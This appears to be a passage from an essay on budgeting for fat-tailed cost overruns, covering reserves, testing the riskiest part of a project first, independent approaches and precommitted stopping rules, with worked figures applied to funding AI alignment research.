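A moderate reserve gives a funder of thin-tailed work a lot of protection. No funder will set aside 31 times the estimate for a project in the fat class, so planners have to change the project as well as the budget. According to the review, Flyvbjerg and Gardner similarly suggest finding the likely causes of the worst overruns and dealing with them in advance. The review objects that nobody knows how much a given amount of such preparation reduces the reserve needed.

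Testing the riskiest part early is usually the cheapest change. Suppose a $10 million program consists of $7 million of routine engineering and a $3 million experiment that has a 40 percent chance of showing that the idea can't work. The team loses an average of $4 million to failure if it does the engineering first, but only $1.2 million if it runs the experiment first. Teams are often tempted to start with the engineering because routine work produces visible progress.

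Independent approaches thin the tail and also reduce the chance of never succeeding. If two approaches each have a 30 percent chance of failing and their failures are unrelated, both fail only 9 percent of the time. But if half of that 30 percent comes from a shared mistake, such as a wrong assumption about how models represent their goals, both fail about 18 percent of the time. Adding a third approach with the same weakness lowers this only to about 15 percent.

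A stopping rule works best if the team sets it before the work starts, because people tend to use what they have already spent to justify spending more. Kahneman later thought that his group should have quit when it heard the forecast for the textbook. A sponsor might agree in advance to review a research program at 1.5 times its estimate, and to stop at 3 times unless the team has passed a test set at the start. A project that has reached 3 times its estimate has an even chance of finishing by 3.9 times the estimate if α is 2.63, or by 5.1 times if α is 1.3, assuming that it finishes at all.

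Stopping rules and large corrections can also end good projects. The review cites a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which reference class forecasting would have blocked some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones. An alignment funder faces the same trade-off, and would often do better to move researchers from one approach to another than to give up on the goal. For first reliance, the sponsor can also stop by not using the system. It would lose money and perhaps a lead over rivals, but it would have time for another attempt.
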